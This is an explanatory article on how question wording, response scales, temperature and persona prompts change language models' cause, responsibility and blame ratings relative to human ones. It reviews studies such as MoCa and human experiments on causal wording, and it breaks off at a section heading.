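# How prompt wording, response scales and personas change language models' blame and causation ratings

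## Blame and causation ratings, and how they are obtained from a language model

Psychologists use vignettes to study how people assign causes and blame. A vignette is a short story followed by a question, and the researcher varies one or a few facts in the story. Researchers now give the same vignettes to large language models and compare the models' answers with people's. Some hope to use models in place of survey participants, while others want to know what moral assumptions underlie a model's advice. In either case the result is usually an agreement score, which summarises how closely the two sets of answers match. The score depends on what the researcher asked, how the question was worded, and what form the model's answer had to take.

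Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, introduce their collection of causal and moral vignettes with a story about a merry-go-round. One of its horses can support only one child. Suzy is already on the horse. Billy does not have permission to get on, but he climbs on anyway, and the horse breaks under the weight of both children. A researcher could ask at least four questions about Billy:

- Cause: Did Billy cause the horse to break?
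- Responsibility: How much responsibility does Billy bear for the broken horse?
- Blame: How much blame does Billy deserve for the broken horse?
- Permissibility: Was it morally permissible for Billy to climb on?

### Why the four questions differ

A causal judgment concerns how the outcome came about. The horse would not have broken without Suzy's weight either, yet people asked about Billy tend to answer yes, because people often pick out the rule-breaker as the cause. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of responsibility and blame from the psychologists Bernard Weiner, Kelly Shaver and Bertram Malle. A responsibility judgment assesses how far a person is accountable for an event, given their causal part in it, their control over it, and mitigating facts such as coercion or ignorance. A blame judgment assesses whether the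 person deserves moral criticism after justifications and excuses are taken into account. A causal role is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for blame. A permissibility judgment concerns whether the act itself was morally allowed.

Small changes to the story pull the answers apart. Suppose an older boy shoves Billy onto the horse. Billy's weight still helps to break it, but he bears little responsibility. Or suppose Billy climbs on to catch Suzy as she slips off. He acted freely and could have foreseen the damage, so he is accountable for it, but his reason removes most or all of the blame. If the horse holds, there is no damage for anyone to have caused, while the permissibility question still has an answer. (Even there, breaking the operator's rule does not settle whether Billy did something morally wrong.)

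Replacing "cause" with "blame" in a prompt therefore changes the question, so a different rating may be correct. A model is unstable if its ratings differ between paraphrases of the same question, such as "How much blame does Billy deserve?" and "How blameworthy is Billy?"

People's judgments of blame and causation also influence one another. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, wrote 18 versions of a story about two employees, Alice and Zoe, who trigger an unforeseen event on the company computer, such as the deletion of important emails, by being logged in at the same time. They asked 1,283 participants who caused the event. Another 739 rated each login from very blameworthy to very praiseworthy. When neither employee had broken a rule, participants tended to see the one who logged in later as the cause. That preference almost vanished when only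 the earlier employee had broken a company policy, even though the policy was unrelated to the emails.

There are two competing explanations for why people see rule-breakers as causes. On the norm violation account, people select abnormal events as causes, and breaking a rule is abnormal. On the culpable control model, people first want to blame the rule-breaker and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. If the culpable control model is right, a causal rating partly reflects blame. A language model could match people's causal answers without sharing either process, so a match on cause is weak evidence of a match on blame.

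Causal questions also differ from one another. Reuter and colleagues avoided asking how much each employee "contributed", because a background condition can contribute. Gravity, for example, contributes to every plane crash, but nobody would name it as the cause.

Whether language models agree with people can depend on which question is asked. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. People and 19 model configurations gave almost the same average rating for that patient's responsibility for the behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale). But the models assigned the patient substantially less fault than people did for not receiving the kidney. They also rated it more unfair to decide by past behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.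 The fault question used a separate set of vignettes and its own scale, so the wording was not the only difference. Still, the agreement about responsibility is limited here to the question about the patient's behaviour.

### From a story to a rating

After settling on the story and the question, the researcher chooses a response format, the form in which the model must answer. Common formats are yes or no, lettered options, a numerical scale and free text. Yu and colleagues ask to what extent an agent is responsible, or to blame, and accept only "high", "medium", "low" or "no". Numerical scales usually have anchor labels, which are words attached to points on the scale. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), which measures acceptability rather than blame, labels every point of a seven-point scale, from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable.

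A response format can leave out part of a judgment. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), the model reads a first-person account of a conflict and returns one of two codes from a Reddit forum, YTA or NTA. YTA means that either the narrator alone or everyone is at fault, while NTA means that either the narrator is not at fault or no one is. The code therefore stays the same if a model moves from blaming only the narrator to blaming everyone.

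A chat model receives the prompt as separate messages. The system message holds standing instructions, and the user message holds the task. In the same study, the system message in some conditions contained a persona instruction, which told the model to answer as a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 cultures. The user message was the same in every condition and gave the question, the permitted answers, the required layout and finally the narrative. The layout put the verdict on the first line and a one-sentence reason below it. The reason cannot inform the verdict because the model writes it afterwards, although a model in "thinking" mode will already have reasoned before its reply begins. Yu and colleagues varied the reasoning by having each model answer directly, reason step by step, revise a first answer, or work through five factors, such as intention and foreknowledge, before judging.

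The input may also include earlier questions. Hosseini and colleagues treated each session as one simulated participant and kept the conversation history, so that a fault rating could depend on the responsibility ratings before it. They ran ten fresh sessions per condition. As a check, they also asked each question on its own, and the overall pattern did not change.

The model splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. There are two ways to get a rating from these probabilities.

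One way to get a rating is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer tokens. Suppose the model answers the question about Billy with a probability of 0.54 for "yes" and 0.18 for "no", with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.54 by the sum of the two gives a graded rating of 0.75, even though the question was yes-or-no. Nie and colleagues did this for the models that exposed their probabilities, and classed an answer as ambiguous if it fell within ten percentage points of 50%.

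The other method is to record the reply the model writes. Nie and colleagues had to use it for chat models, whose providers did not supply token probabilities. They drew ten replies to a few stories at a high temperature (a setting explained below) and got the same reply every time. They then took a single reply per story, scoring the chosen answer as a probability of 1 and "not sure" as 0.5. A firm yes and a narrow yes get the same score under this method, so they warn against comparing the chat models' results with those of the other models.

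Researchers also need a rule for extracting the answer from a written reply. The program that Yu and colleagues used takes the last valid answer in a marked box. If there is none, it takes whichever of the four label words appears last in the reply. It leaves unreadable replies out of the accuracy figure, so a model can score well even if it fails to answer some questions.

A model's answer may be ambiguous even when the word itself is readable. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked models in six languages for moral evaluations of acts, such as whether an act was wrong. They list three reasons why two ways of obtaining an answer can give different results: chance differences between replies, systematic effects of wording, order and format, and the rule that turns an opening "yes" into a verdict. Collecting more replies helps only with the chance differences, so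 it doesn't settle what "yes" means in reply to a negative question.

### Temperature and differences between runs

When a model writes, software draws each token at random, weighted by its probability. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice under the control of the temperature. In the usual formula the model gives each token i a score z, and at temperature T the token's probability is

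p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. A low temperature exaggerates the lead of the likeliest token and a high one reduces it.

Temperature changes how often a model gives its less favoured answer, even though its underlying preference stays the same. For the model that favours "yes" over "no" about Billy by three to one, ignoring all other tokens, one run in four gives "no" at temperature 1. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* used 0.6 for three of its models, which raises the odds to about 6.2 to one, so roughly one run in seven gives "no". *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* used 0.2, at which about one run in 240 gives "no". Researchers cannot always use the same temperature for every model, because some models, such as GPT-5 mini, accept no temperature value. GPT-5 mini was the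 fourth model in the blame study and ran at its default.

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory every run is identical. Yu and colleagues used this setting for their locally run models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why replies from commercial services still vary at temperature 0. A server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers, and because computers round at each step, a different order gives a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes which token is most likely, and the replies differ from that point on.

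tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) summarises the test that Thinking Machines ran. A thousand identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all thousand were identical. A one-word verdict would have ended long before the 103rd token, whereas a verdict after a page of reasoning would not. Reading token probabilities is no escape, because the probabilities themselves vary. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is notable except where a probability is very close to 0 or 1. Stories on which the model is torn are the ones most exposed.

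The amount of variation differs between models. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b. These figures count any difference in the text, but two differently worded replies may contain the same verdict. For judgments, a more useful measure is the noise floor, the rate at which a model's verdict changes when an identical prompt is repeated. The noise floor is a baseline for the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a change to the prompt. If the noise floor is 7%, a flip rate of 8% after a paraphrase is little evidence that the paraphrase had an effect.

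Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. If the runs are independent, the mean of 25 runs has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single run. Averaging does not remove the effect of the prompt, however many runs are used. That effect can be a constant shift, which moves the rating of every story by the same number of points, as a harsher anchor label at the top of a blame scale might. It can also differ from story to story, raising blame in some and lowering it in others, so that the average across stories hardly changes.

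*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in blame verdicts after edits to the stories themselves. Some edits changed verdicts about equally in both directions, while others shifted them in one direction. When narrators criticised themselves, verdicts moved towards blaming them. Even self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator, by 1.9 percentage points. These cues add content that might reasonably matter, so they illustrate the two patterns better than they measure instability. Separating both patterns from random variation requires a variance decomposition, which needs several stories, several prompts and several runs of each.

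### What the agreement scores measure

Exact agreement, often called "accuracy", is the share of items on which the model and people give the same label. A model can score well on it by always giving the most common label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The two experts who supplied the human labels for Yu and colleagues agreed on 86.8% of questions, with an average kappa of 0.826.

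Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The common version, Pearson's, equals 1 when the two sets, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its steepness or position. Spearman's version uses only the rank order. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's rating and the human one, in the units of the scale.

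AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when people's answers are yes or no and the model's are graded. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen story to which people said yes than to a randomly chosen story to which they said no. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. Nie and colleagues compute AUC only on stories where people were not evenly split.

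A constructed example shows how these scores can diverge. Five stories have mean human blame ratings of 20, 40, 55, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. One model rates them under three prompts, with enough runs that random variation is negligible. Each rating under Prompt B is 25 points lower than under Prompt A. Prompt C gives the same ratings as Prompt A, except that two of them are swapped. For the verdicts, kappa and AUC, a human rating above 50 counts as "blameworthy".

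| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 25, 40, 60, 72, 85 | 0, 15, 35, 47, 60 | 25, 40, 85, 72, 60 |
| Average rating | 56.4 | 31.4 | 56.4 |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.4 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| Verdicts on the human side of 50 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cohen's kappa on those verdicts | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

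Correlation alone would not distinguish Prompt A from Prompt B. Under B, the model's ratings differ from people's by nearly 24 points on average, and it clears two characters whom people find blameworthy. Huang and colleagues report mean absolute differences alongside correlations because a high correlation can hide changes in individual judgments.

Prompt C leaves the average rating and all five verdicts the same as under Prompt A, so a test for an overall shift, a count of flipped verdicts and a kappa would show no problem. But the story that people find most blameworthy drops to third place, and the correlation falls to 0.66. AUC doesn't detect either problem, because the three "blameworthy" stories score above the other two under every prompt.

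Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence in real results. For most of the 32 models they tested, exact agreement with people was higher on responsibility than on blame, while rank correlation was higher on blame. They suggest that models can match people's ranking of the agents without matching the precise level of blame. Part of the contrast may also arise because they computed exact agreement on all their questions but rank correlation only within the controlled vignettes, each of which has two or three agents to rank.

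The effect of Prompt B is also easier to correct than that of Prompt C. Adding 25 points to every Prompt B rating gives exactly the Prompt A ratings. For Prompt C, the best constant adjustment is to subtract 2 points from every rating, which reduces the mean error only from 13.4 to 13.0.

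## How question form changes people's own answers

People's ratings also change when an experimenter rewords a question, replaces the answer labels or asks about more of the story. Researchers who compare language models with people usually treat the human answers as fixed. To judge whether a model is unstable, they need to know how much people's ratings shift under the same change.

### Wrong, impermissible or blameworthy

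Moral psychologists ask whether an act is appropriate, right, wrong or permissible, and often treat these words as synonyms when interpreting the answers. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, tested this assumption by giving 660 people three dilemmas and varying which of seven moral terms the question used. The differences between terms were subtle but not random. Changing the legal status of the act affected ratings under every term, but most when the question was about impermissibility. Perhaps people interpret "permissible" partly as a question about rules. Participants judged the act more harshly when the term drew attention to its utilitarian side, which the researchers attribute to participants protecting their reputations.

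The earlier evidence that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal review is mixed. In one experiment with 15 vignettes, online participants were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. Adding "morally" before the adjective made disgusting acts seem more acceptable. All these effects were small.

Ratings can correctly differ between these moral words, as they can between "cause" and "blame". For example, someone who refuses to share lunch with a hungry colleague may act wrongly without doing anything impermissible. But people's ratings differ so little between the words that if a model's average rating changed by several points between "wrong" and "blameworthy", its pattern would not match theirs.

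### Is every link in a causal chain a cause?

The wording of a causal question can matter far more. The clearest evidence comes from a dispute that Livengood and Sytsma (2020) began in *Actual Causation and Compositionality*. Many philosophical theories imply what they call the compositionality constraint, which says that if one event causes another through intermediate steps, each step is both an effect of the first event and a cause of the last. For example, if flicking the first domino in a row causes the last one to fall, the flick also causes each domino in between to fall, and each of those falls causes the last one. Livengood and Sytsma found the constraint plausible, but they doubted that ordinary causal statements fit it when a guilty person acts through an innocent intermediary.

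In one of Livengood and Sytsma's stories, Amy poisons her daughter Jessica's cup and leaves town. The babysitter, Courtney, serves juice in the cup, and Jessica dies. Participants rated the statement "Amy caused Jessica's death" and the same statement about Courtney from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The means were 7.00 for Amy and 2.06 for Courtney. Another story describes a murder step by step, from the trigger to the hammer, the gunpowder and the bullet. The 51 participants agreed that the gunman caused the death (mean 6.71) but not that the hammer (2.49) or the gunpowder (2.28) did. Livengood and Sytsma argue that the ordinary word "cause" is partly evaluative, with a meaning close to "responsible", and that people therefore do not apply it to a blameless babysitter.

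Bauer and Romann (2022), in *Answers at Gunpoint*, suspected that the participants had really answered a question about responsibility. They kept the revolver story, divided it into eight events, and asked whether each event caused each later one, for 28 statements in all. This time a majority of the 52 participants strongly agreed with every statement, including the one that releasing the hammer caused the death.

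However, several things had changed at once. The statements were about events ("releasing the hammer") instead of objects ("the hammer"), there were seven times as many of them, and the participants were students in Germany reading English as a foreign language. The constraint also predicts that people will accept every one of these statements, so a participant who kept agreeing regardless of content would have produced the same data. In *The Revolver Case Revisited*, Bauer (2021) concludes that answers seem to depend on the whole set of questions as well as on their wording, and admits not knowing which explanation of the difference is best.

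Bauer and Kornmesser (2023), in *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*, separated some of these changes in 16 studies, all in German. They analysed answers from 1,189 people and excluded another 1,370, more than half of those who took part, for failing questions about the story. With the original wording they obtained almost the original result for the babysitter. Then they altered the statement, using a different group of people for each version:

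| Statement about the babysitter | Mean agreement (1–7) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| She caused the child's death | 2.00 | 1.57–2.43 |
| Her action of giving the child the poisoned cup caused the death | 3.45 | 2.82–4.07 |
| The action caused the death (babysitter not named) | 4.64 | 4.12–5.16 |
| Her action caused the child to ingest poison | 5.12 | 4.50–5.73 |
| Without her action, the child would not have died that evening | 5.95 | 5.55–6.36 |
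| Without her action, the child would not have ingested poison | 6.17 | 5.70–6.64 |

Bauer and Kornmesser conclude that people do see the intermediate steps as causes, as long as the question doesn't lead them to read "cause" as "responsible".

Their data support a weaker conclusion. The disputed part of the constraint is that each intermediate step causes the final outcome. Only the first three rows test this in causal terms, and their highest mean is not far above the scale's midpoint of 4. The fourth row uses a different effect. The last two drop the word "cause" and are about what would have happened otherwise. That is a weaker requirement, since the child also would not have died that evening if her parents had never met. Even at the end of the chain, mean agreement that the child's own ingesting of poison caused her death was only 4.28, which was not significantly different from the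 midpoint. Livengood and Sytsma can easily explain that result, since the child is blameless.

A third story shows that "would it have happened otherwise?" and "did this cause it?" are different questions. A pipe bursts in a laboratory and water runs into an electrical outlet. A safety switch cuts the power, a lamp goes out, and an experiment on plants is ruined. Agreement that the switch caused the ruin averaged 4.12. Agreement that the experiment would have survived if the switch had not cut the power was, if anything, lower, at 3.36. Bauer and Kornmesser suggest that participants expected the water to short the circuit anyway. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Agreement that cutting the power caused the lamp to go out was higher, at 6.25.

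A researcher can compare models with people without settling what the concept of causation includes. When the wording of the statement changed, people's mean rating rose from 2 to about 6, although the babysitter's part in the story stayed the same. If a model's ratings shifted in the same way, the model would look badly unstable to a researcher who had treated the statements as paraphrases.

### Yes or no, how much, and in what order

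Causal questions also differ in the kind of answer they request. In *Productive causation and compositionality*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas distinguish the yes-or-no question of whether an event was a cause from the graded question of whether it was a more important cause than others. A third question is which verb fits, such as "caused" or "allowed". In their example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy lets it pass although he could easily catch it. The bottle would have survived if either had acted differently, but people tend to say that Suzy's throw caused it to break and that Billy's inaction allowed it to. Someone could answer "yes" about both children and still rate Suzy much higher without contradicting themselves.

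A graded scale can also hide a disagreement that a yes-or-no question would reveal. In the original revolver study, Bauer and Romann describe ratings of the statement that the bullet caused the death as bimodal, meaning they clustered around two separate points on the scale. The mean was 4.37, which on its own would suggest that people considered the bullet only partly a cause. A model that always answered 4 would come close to that mean but resemble few of the participants.

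Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, cite evidence that framing and order can reverse people's moral choices. They also cite evidence that human moral judgments are transitive once the analysis allows for some variation between choices. If judgments are transitive, someone who judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, also judges A worse than C. People can therefore waver on particular choices while their choices as a whole still fit a ranking.

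Neighbouring questions may influence answers even when their order stays the same. Participants in the poisoned-cup studies saw the statements about the mother and the babysitter on one screen, and the contrast with a murderer may have made the babysitter look less like a cause. A model that receives each statement in a fresh session does not get that contrast, so its task is not quite the same.

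### The same changes for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same altered instructions. The human participants rated how offensive a text was or chose an emotion label for it; they did not judge cause or blame. Each task had a base prompt and nine altered versions. Ten US annotators judged each text under each version, and no annotator saw more than one version of a task. Five open-weight models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B, each gave 100 answers per text and version at a temperature of 0.6.

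Li and colleagues measured the effect of each change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers under the base prompt and those under the altered one. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the human answers, they also ran chi-squared tests. In the table, "shift" marks a statistically significant change in people's answers (p < 0.05), and the numbers give the lowest and highest divergence among the five models.

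| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Emotion: people | Emotion: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | shift | 0.19–0.57 | shift | 0.35–0.48 |
| Labels reversed or shuffled | shift | 0.18–0.48 | no shift | 0.12–0.25 |
| Typing errors in labels | no shift | 0.09–0.51 | shift | 0.14–0.35 |
| Labels in capitals | no shift | 0.11–0.45 | no shift | 0.04–0.20 |
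| Definitions added | shift | 0.16–0.33 | no shift | 0.08–0.13 |
| Confidence score requested | shift | 0.19–0.43 | no shift | 0.09–0.22 |
| Request to be careful | no shift | 0.04–0.15 | shift | 0.04–0.09 |
| Conjunction altered | no shift | 0.03–0.10 | no shift | 0.02–0.04 |

New labels changed the answers of both people and models in both tasks. This change most resembles giving a blame scale new anchor labels or a different number of points. Some of the effect is unavoidable, because adding or removing options changes which answers are possible. Capital letters were the clearest case of a change that affected only models. Two of the five models shifted substantially on offensiveness (0.35 and 0.45), while people showed no significant change in either task. The request to be careful changed people's answers on emotion but barely changed the models'.

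Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models, although each change significantly shifted people's answers in one task. But with 18 tests, about one should reach significance by chance, and the result for reversed labels was barely significant. The tests also treated all answers as independent, although each annotator gave 20, so a few unusually severe raters in one group could have produced an apparent shift.

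The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but this doesn't show that people are more sensitive to question form, because each human distribution contained only ten answers and small samples differ more by chance. Even the altered conjunction, which had no significant effect on people, produced human divergences of 0.31 and 0.32. A human divergence of about 0.3 is therefore close to what chance alone would produce in this experiment, and only the new emotion labels produced one well above that, at 0.44.

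Divergence also does not show the direction of a change. If new labels made people harsher and a model more lenient, both could receive the same score, so similar scores do not establish that people and models moved together. Comparing their answers directly is slightly more informative. On offensiveness, the divergence between Llama-3.1-8B and people was 0.52 when both had the original labels, 0.58 when only the model had a set with a different number of labels, and 0.51 when both had the new set. An agreement study can thus create some disagreement by giving the model a different scale from the one its human participants used.

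For ratings on a common scale, a simple subtraction keeps the direction. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's mean ratings under two forms of a question, and m₁ and m₂ the model's. The model's excess shift is

(m₂ − m₁) − (h₂ − h₁).

People's mean rating was 3.95 points higher for the statement that the child would not have died without the babysitter's action than for the statement that the babysitter caused the death. A model that answered 6 to both would have a flip rate of zero but an excess shift of −3.95, because its answer did not change with the meaning. A model that went from 2.5 to 6.5 would have an excess shift of 0.05. If a change does not affect people's ratings, such as putting the labels in capitals, any shift in the model's ratings beyond its noise floor counts as a fault.

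The subtraction has to be done separately for each story. The same rewording raised people's agreement by almost four points in the babysitter story but not at all in the safety switch story, so a model whose ratings rose by four points in both would match the change in people's agreement only in the first.

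## Agreement studies with one prompt, and what happened when the prompt changed

Three studies compare language models with people on cause, permissibility, responsibility or blame. Their prompts varied a little, but none set out to measure how much its scores depended on how the questions were asked. Two replications of other studies did, and each overturned part of a published finding by changing the prompt. Those replications concerned moral choices and advice, so they are only indirect evidence about blame and causation.

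### Cause and permissibility in MoCa

Nie and colleagues built MoCa by transcribing 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgment and 62 stories from four papers on moral dilemmas. The stories differ in factors such as whether someone broke a norm or whether the harm would have happened anyway. For every story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question, about causation for the first set and moral permissibility for the second.

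Nie and colleagues sorted people's answers to each story into "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", using the same ten-point band around 50% as for the models, and counted how often a model's class matched people's. People were often split, with 46 of the causal stories and 29 of the moral ones in the ambiguous class.

Of the models, GPT-4 agreed with people most often on both tasks, at 43.1% on cause (plus or minus 5.9 points) and 41.9% on permissibility (plus or minus 8.9). Answering "no" to every causal question would have matched people on 34.7% of the stories, somewhat below GPT-4's score. On the moral stories, answering "not sure" every time would have matched people on 46.8%, which is higher than any model's score.

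Alpaca-7B had the lowest mean absolute error on the causal stories, 0.28 against GPT-4's 0.44. But its AUC was 0.51, so it was barely better than chance at separating the stories where people said yes from those where they said no.

Hedging can produce this combination. Suppose 70% of people say that an event was the cause. A firm "yes" is off by 0.30 and a firm "no" by 0.70. An answer of 0.5 is off by only 0.20, and a model can give it without understanding the story. If a share p of people give the majority answer, an answer of 0.5 has an error of p − 0.5, while a firm answer has an error of 1 − p if it sides with the majority and p if it does not. When p is below 0.75, answering 0.5 gives a smaller error than even a firm answer that sides with the majority. When p is 0.9, a model that always gives firm answers must side with the majority on more than 62.5% of such stories to have a lower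 average error than one that always answers 0.5.

Alpaca's other causal scores are also close to those of a model that always answers 0.5. Such a model would have an agreement of 31.9%, an AUC of 0.5 and a cross-entropy (an error measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes) of 0.69. Alpaca's figures were 32.3%, 0.51 and 0.65. Many "not sure" replies, which counted as 0.5, would explain these scores. GPT-4's cross-entropy was 1.89 because its firm replies counted as certainties, so each mistake added a large penalty.

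Nie and colleagues consider such overall scores uninformative, so they measured how each factor changed the answers. They took the average rate of "yes" on stories with a given attribute and subtracted the average on stories with the opposite attribute. People were about 25 points more likely to call an event the cause when it was abnormal, and the effect was stronger in text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Broken rules affected people's answers more than merely unusual events did, but the reverse was true for that model and ChatGPT. On the moral stories, people were less willing to accept harm done by personal force, such as a push, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same pattern. People also found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model's answers clearly showed this difference.

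These profiles also depended partly on the prompt. Changing the prompting method could change how much weight a model gave to abnormality or to whether the agent benefited, but it had little effect on the weight given to whether the harm was inevitable. The estimates are less reliable than those from a true experiment because the stories came from existing papers and their attributes were not assigned at random.

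Misreading does not seem to explain GPT-4's disagreements with people. Nie and colleagues asked models to each explain 20 of their answers that differed from people's. They found no misstated facts in GPT-4's explanations, compared with 11 of 20 explanations that misstated a fact from the much smaller text-curie-001.

### Searching for the prompt that agrees best

Nie and colleagues also searched for a prompt that would bring models' answers closer to people's, with a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer. The program gave a model five stories with people's answers, attributed the answers to someone called James, and had the model complete the sentence "James is a ...". It then scored each completion by how probable it made the human answers. The researchers put the highest-scoring sentence in front of the stories.

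For permissibility, the search's best result with text-davinci-002 was "James is a consequentialist" (someone who judges acts by their outcomes). The table shows both models' scores before and after the search.

| Model and judgment | Agreement before | Agreement after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, cause | 37.8% | 38.5% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| text-davinci-003, cause | 41.3% | 40.6% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
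| text-davinci-002, permissibility | 32.3% | 40.4% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| text-davinci-003, permissibility | 20.2% | 33.3% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The improvement from 32.3% to 40.4% is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (about 24% to 40% and about 32% to 49%). Comparing the two prompts story by story would be a more sensitive test. The fall in AUC fits poorly with the idea that the prompt made the model more humanlike. With the consequentialist prompt, the model did slightly worse than chance at telling the 23 "yes" stories from the 10 "no" stories.

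Agreement can rise even as a model loses the ability to separate the acts people accept from those they reject. If a prompt pushes answers towards the middle, more of them match the 29 ambiguous stories. If it pushes answers towards "yes", the model gains more matches among the 23 "yes" stories than it loses among the 10 "no" stories. Cross-entropy for text-davinci-002 fell from 0.74 to 0.63, which fits a move towards the middle.

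The winning sentence also does not describe the participants. In one story, killing five children in an orphanage would save hundreds of others, and people overwhelmingly rejected the killing. Nie and colleagues warn against inferring from the prompt that people reasoned as consequentialists.

The search did not improve agreement on causal judgments, where the best completions were generic praise such as "good student" and "trustworthy source". Persona instructions also changed agreement on permissibility much more than agreement on cause. These models' causal answers may have been more stable, or the searches may have lacked a sentence that bears on causation as directly as "consequentialist" bears on permissibility.

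### Blame and credit for lifting a box

A yes-or-no question can hide differences of degree. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked for ratings instead. Their prompts described a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, the greatest force they can exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. A contestant's force is their strength times their effort, and the team succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box.

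In each of the 55 scenarios, the contestants were equal in strength, effort or force. The model used a scale from 0 (no blame or credit) to 10 (very high) to rate how much a contestant was to be blamed for the loss after a failure, or credited for the victory after a success. "Blame" in this study means responsibility for a failure, which is broader than deserved moral criticism.

Xiang and colleagues used four prompts for each scenario because they asked about each contestant separately and listed the contestants in both orders. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a model that gave 5 a probability of 40% and 10 a probability of 60% received a rating of 8. The human ratings came from two earlier studies. In a second experiment, the question was how large a bonus to give each contestant. The correlations between the models' ratings and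 people's were as follows.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after a failure | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Credit after a success | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Bonus after a failure | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bonus after a success | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o-mini's credit ratings closely tracked people's, but its blame ratings were unrelated to theirs, so a study that asked only about credit would have overestimated how well the model can stand in for people. All three models correlated better with people on the bonus question about the same failures than on the blame question, but the bonus question measures a different judgment and is not a paraphrase.

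Even the high correlations for credit do not mean that models and people judged in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben fail to lift a box of weight 8. Ann has a strength of 4 and uses 75% of it, while Ben has a strength of 6 and uses 50%, so each exerts a force of 3. Someone who considers only force will blame them equally, but someone who considers effort will blame Ben more. Someone who considers what each could have changed will also blame Ben more, because he could have saved the lift by using 84% of his strength, while Ann could not have saved it even at full effort.

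Xiang and colleagues turned considerations like these into seven formulas and correlated each with the ratings. The formula that best fitted people's ratings averages two parts. The first is lack of effort, which is 0.25 for Ann and 0.50 for Ben. The second depends on how likely each contestant was to change the outcome by trying harder. Ben could have chosen any of 50 higher effort levels, from 51% to 100%, and 17 of them would have lifted the box, so his probability is 0.34. Ann's is 0. The second part averages a contestant's own probability and one minus their partner's, which gives Ann 0.33 and Ben 0.67. The full formula therefore gives Ann about 0.29 and Ben 0.59, about twice as much.

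This formula correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 after failures and 0.90 after successes. The formula based on force alone fitted all three models' ratings best overall. The models gave similar blame to two contestants who exerted equal force, whereas people blamed the stronger one, who had tried less. When the contestants made equal effort, people blamed them about equally, but the models blamed the weaker one more.

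Judgments based on force and judgments based on effort often favour the same contestant. If two contestants are equally strong, the one who tries harder also exerts more force. A high correlation therefore depends partly on the mix of scenarios. A test with more pairs of equal force should lower the correlation, even with the same model and wording.

Printing the contestants in both orders is a sensible precaution, because any preference a model has for whoever comes first cancels out when the two orders are averaged. The correlations in the table do not show how strong any such preference was, and they were measured with only one wording and one pair of anchor labels.

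### Responsibility and blame on cases where experts agree

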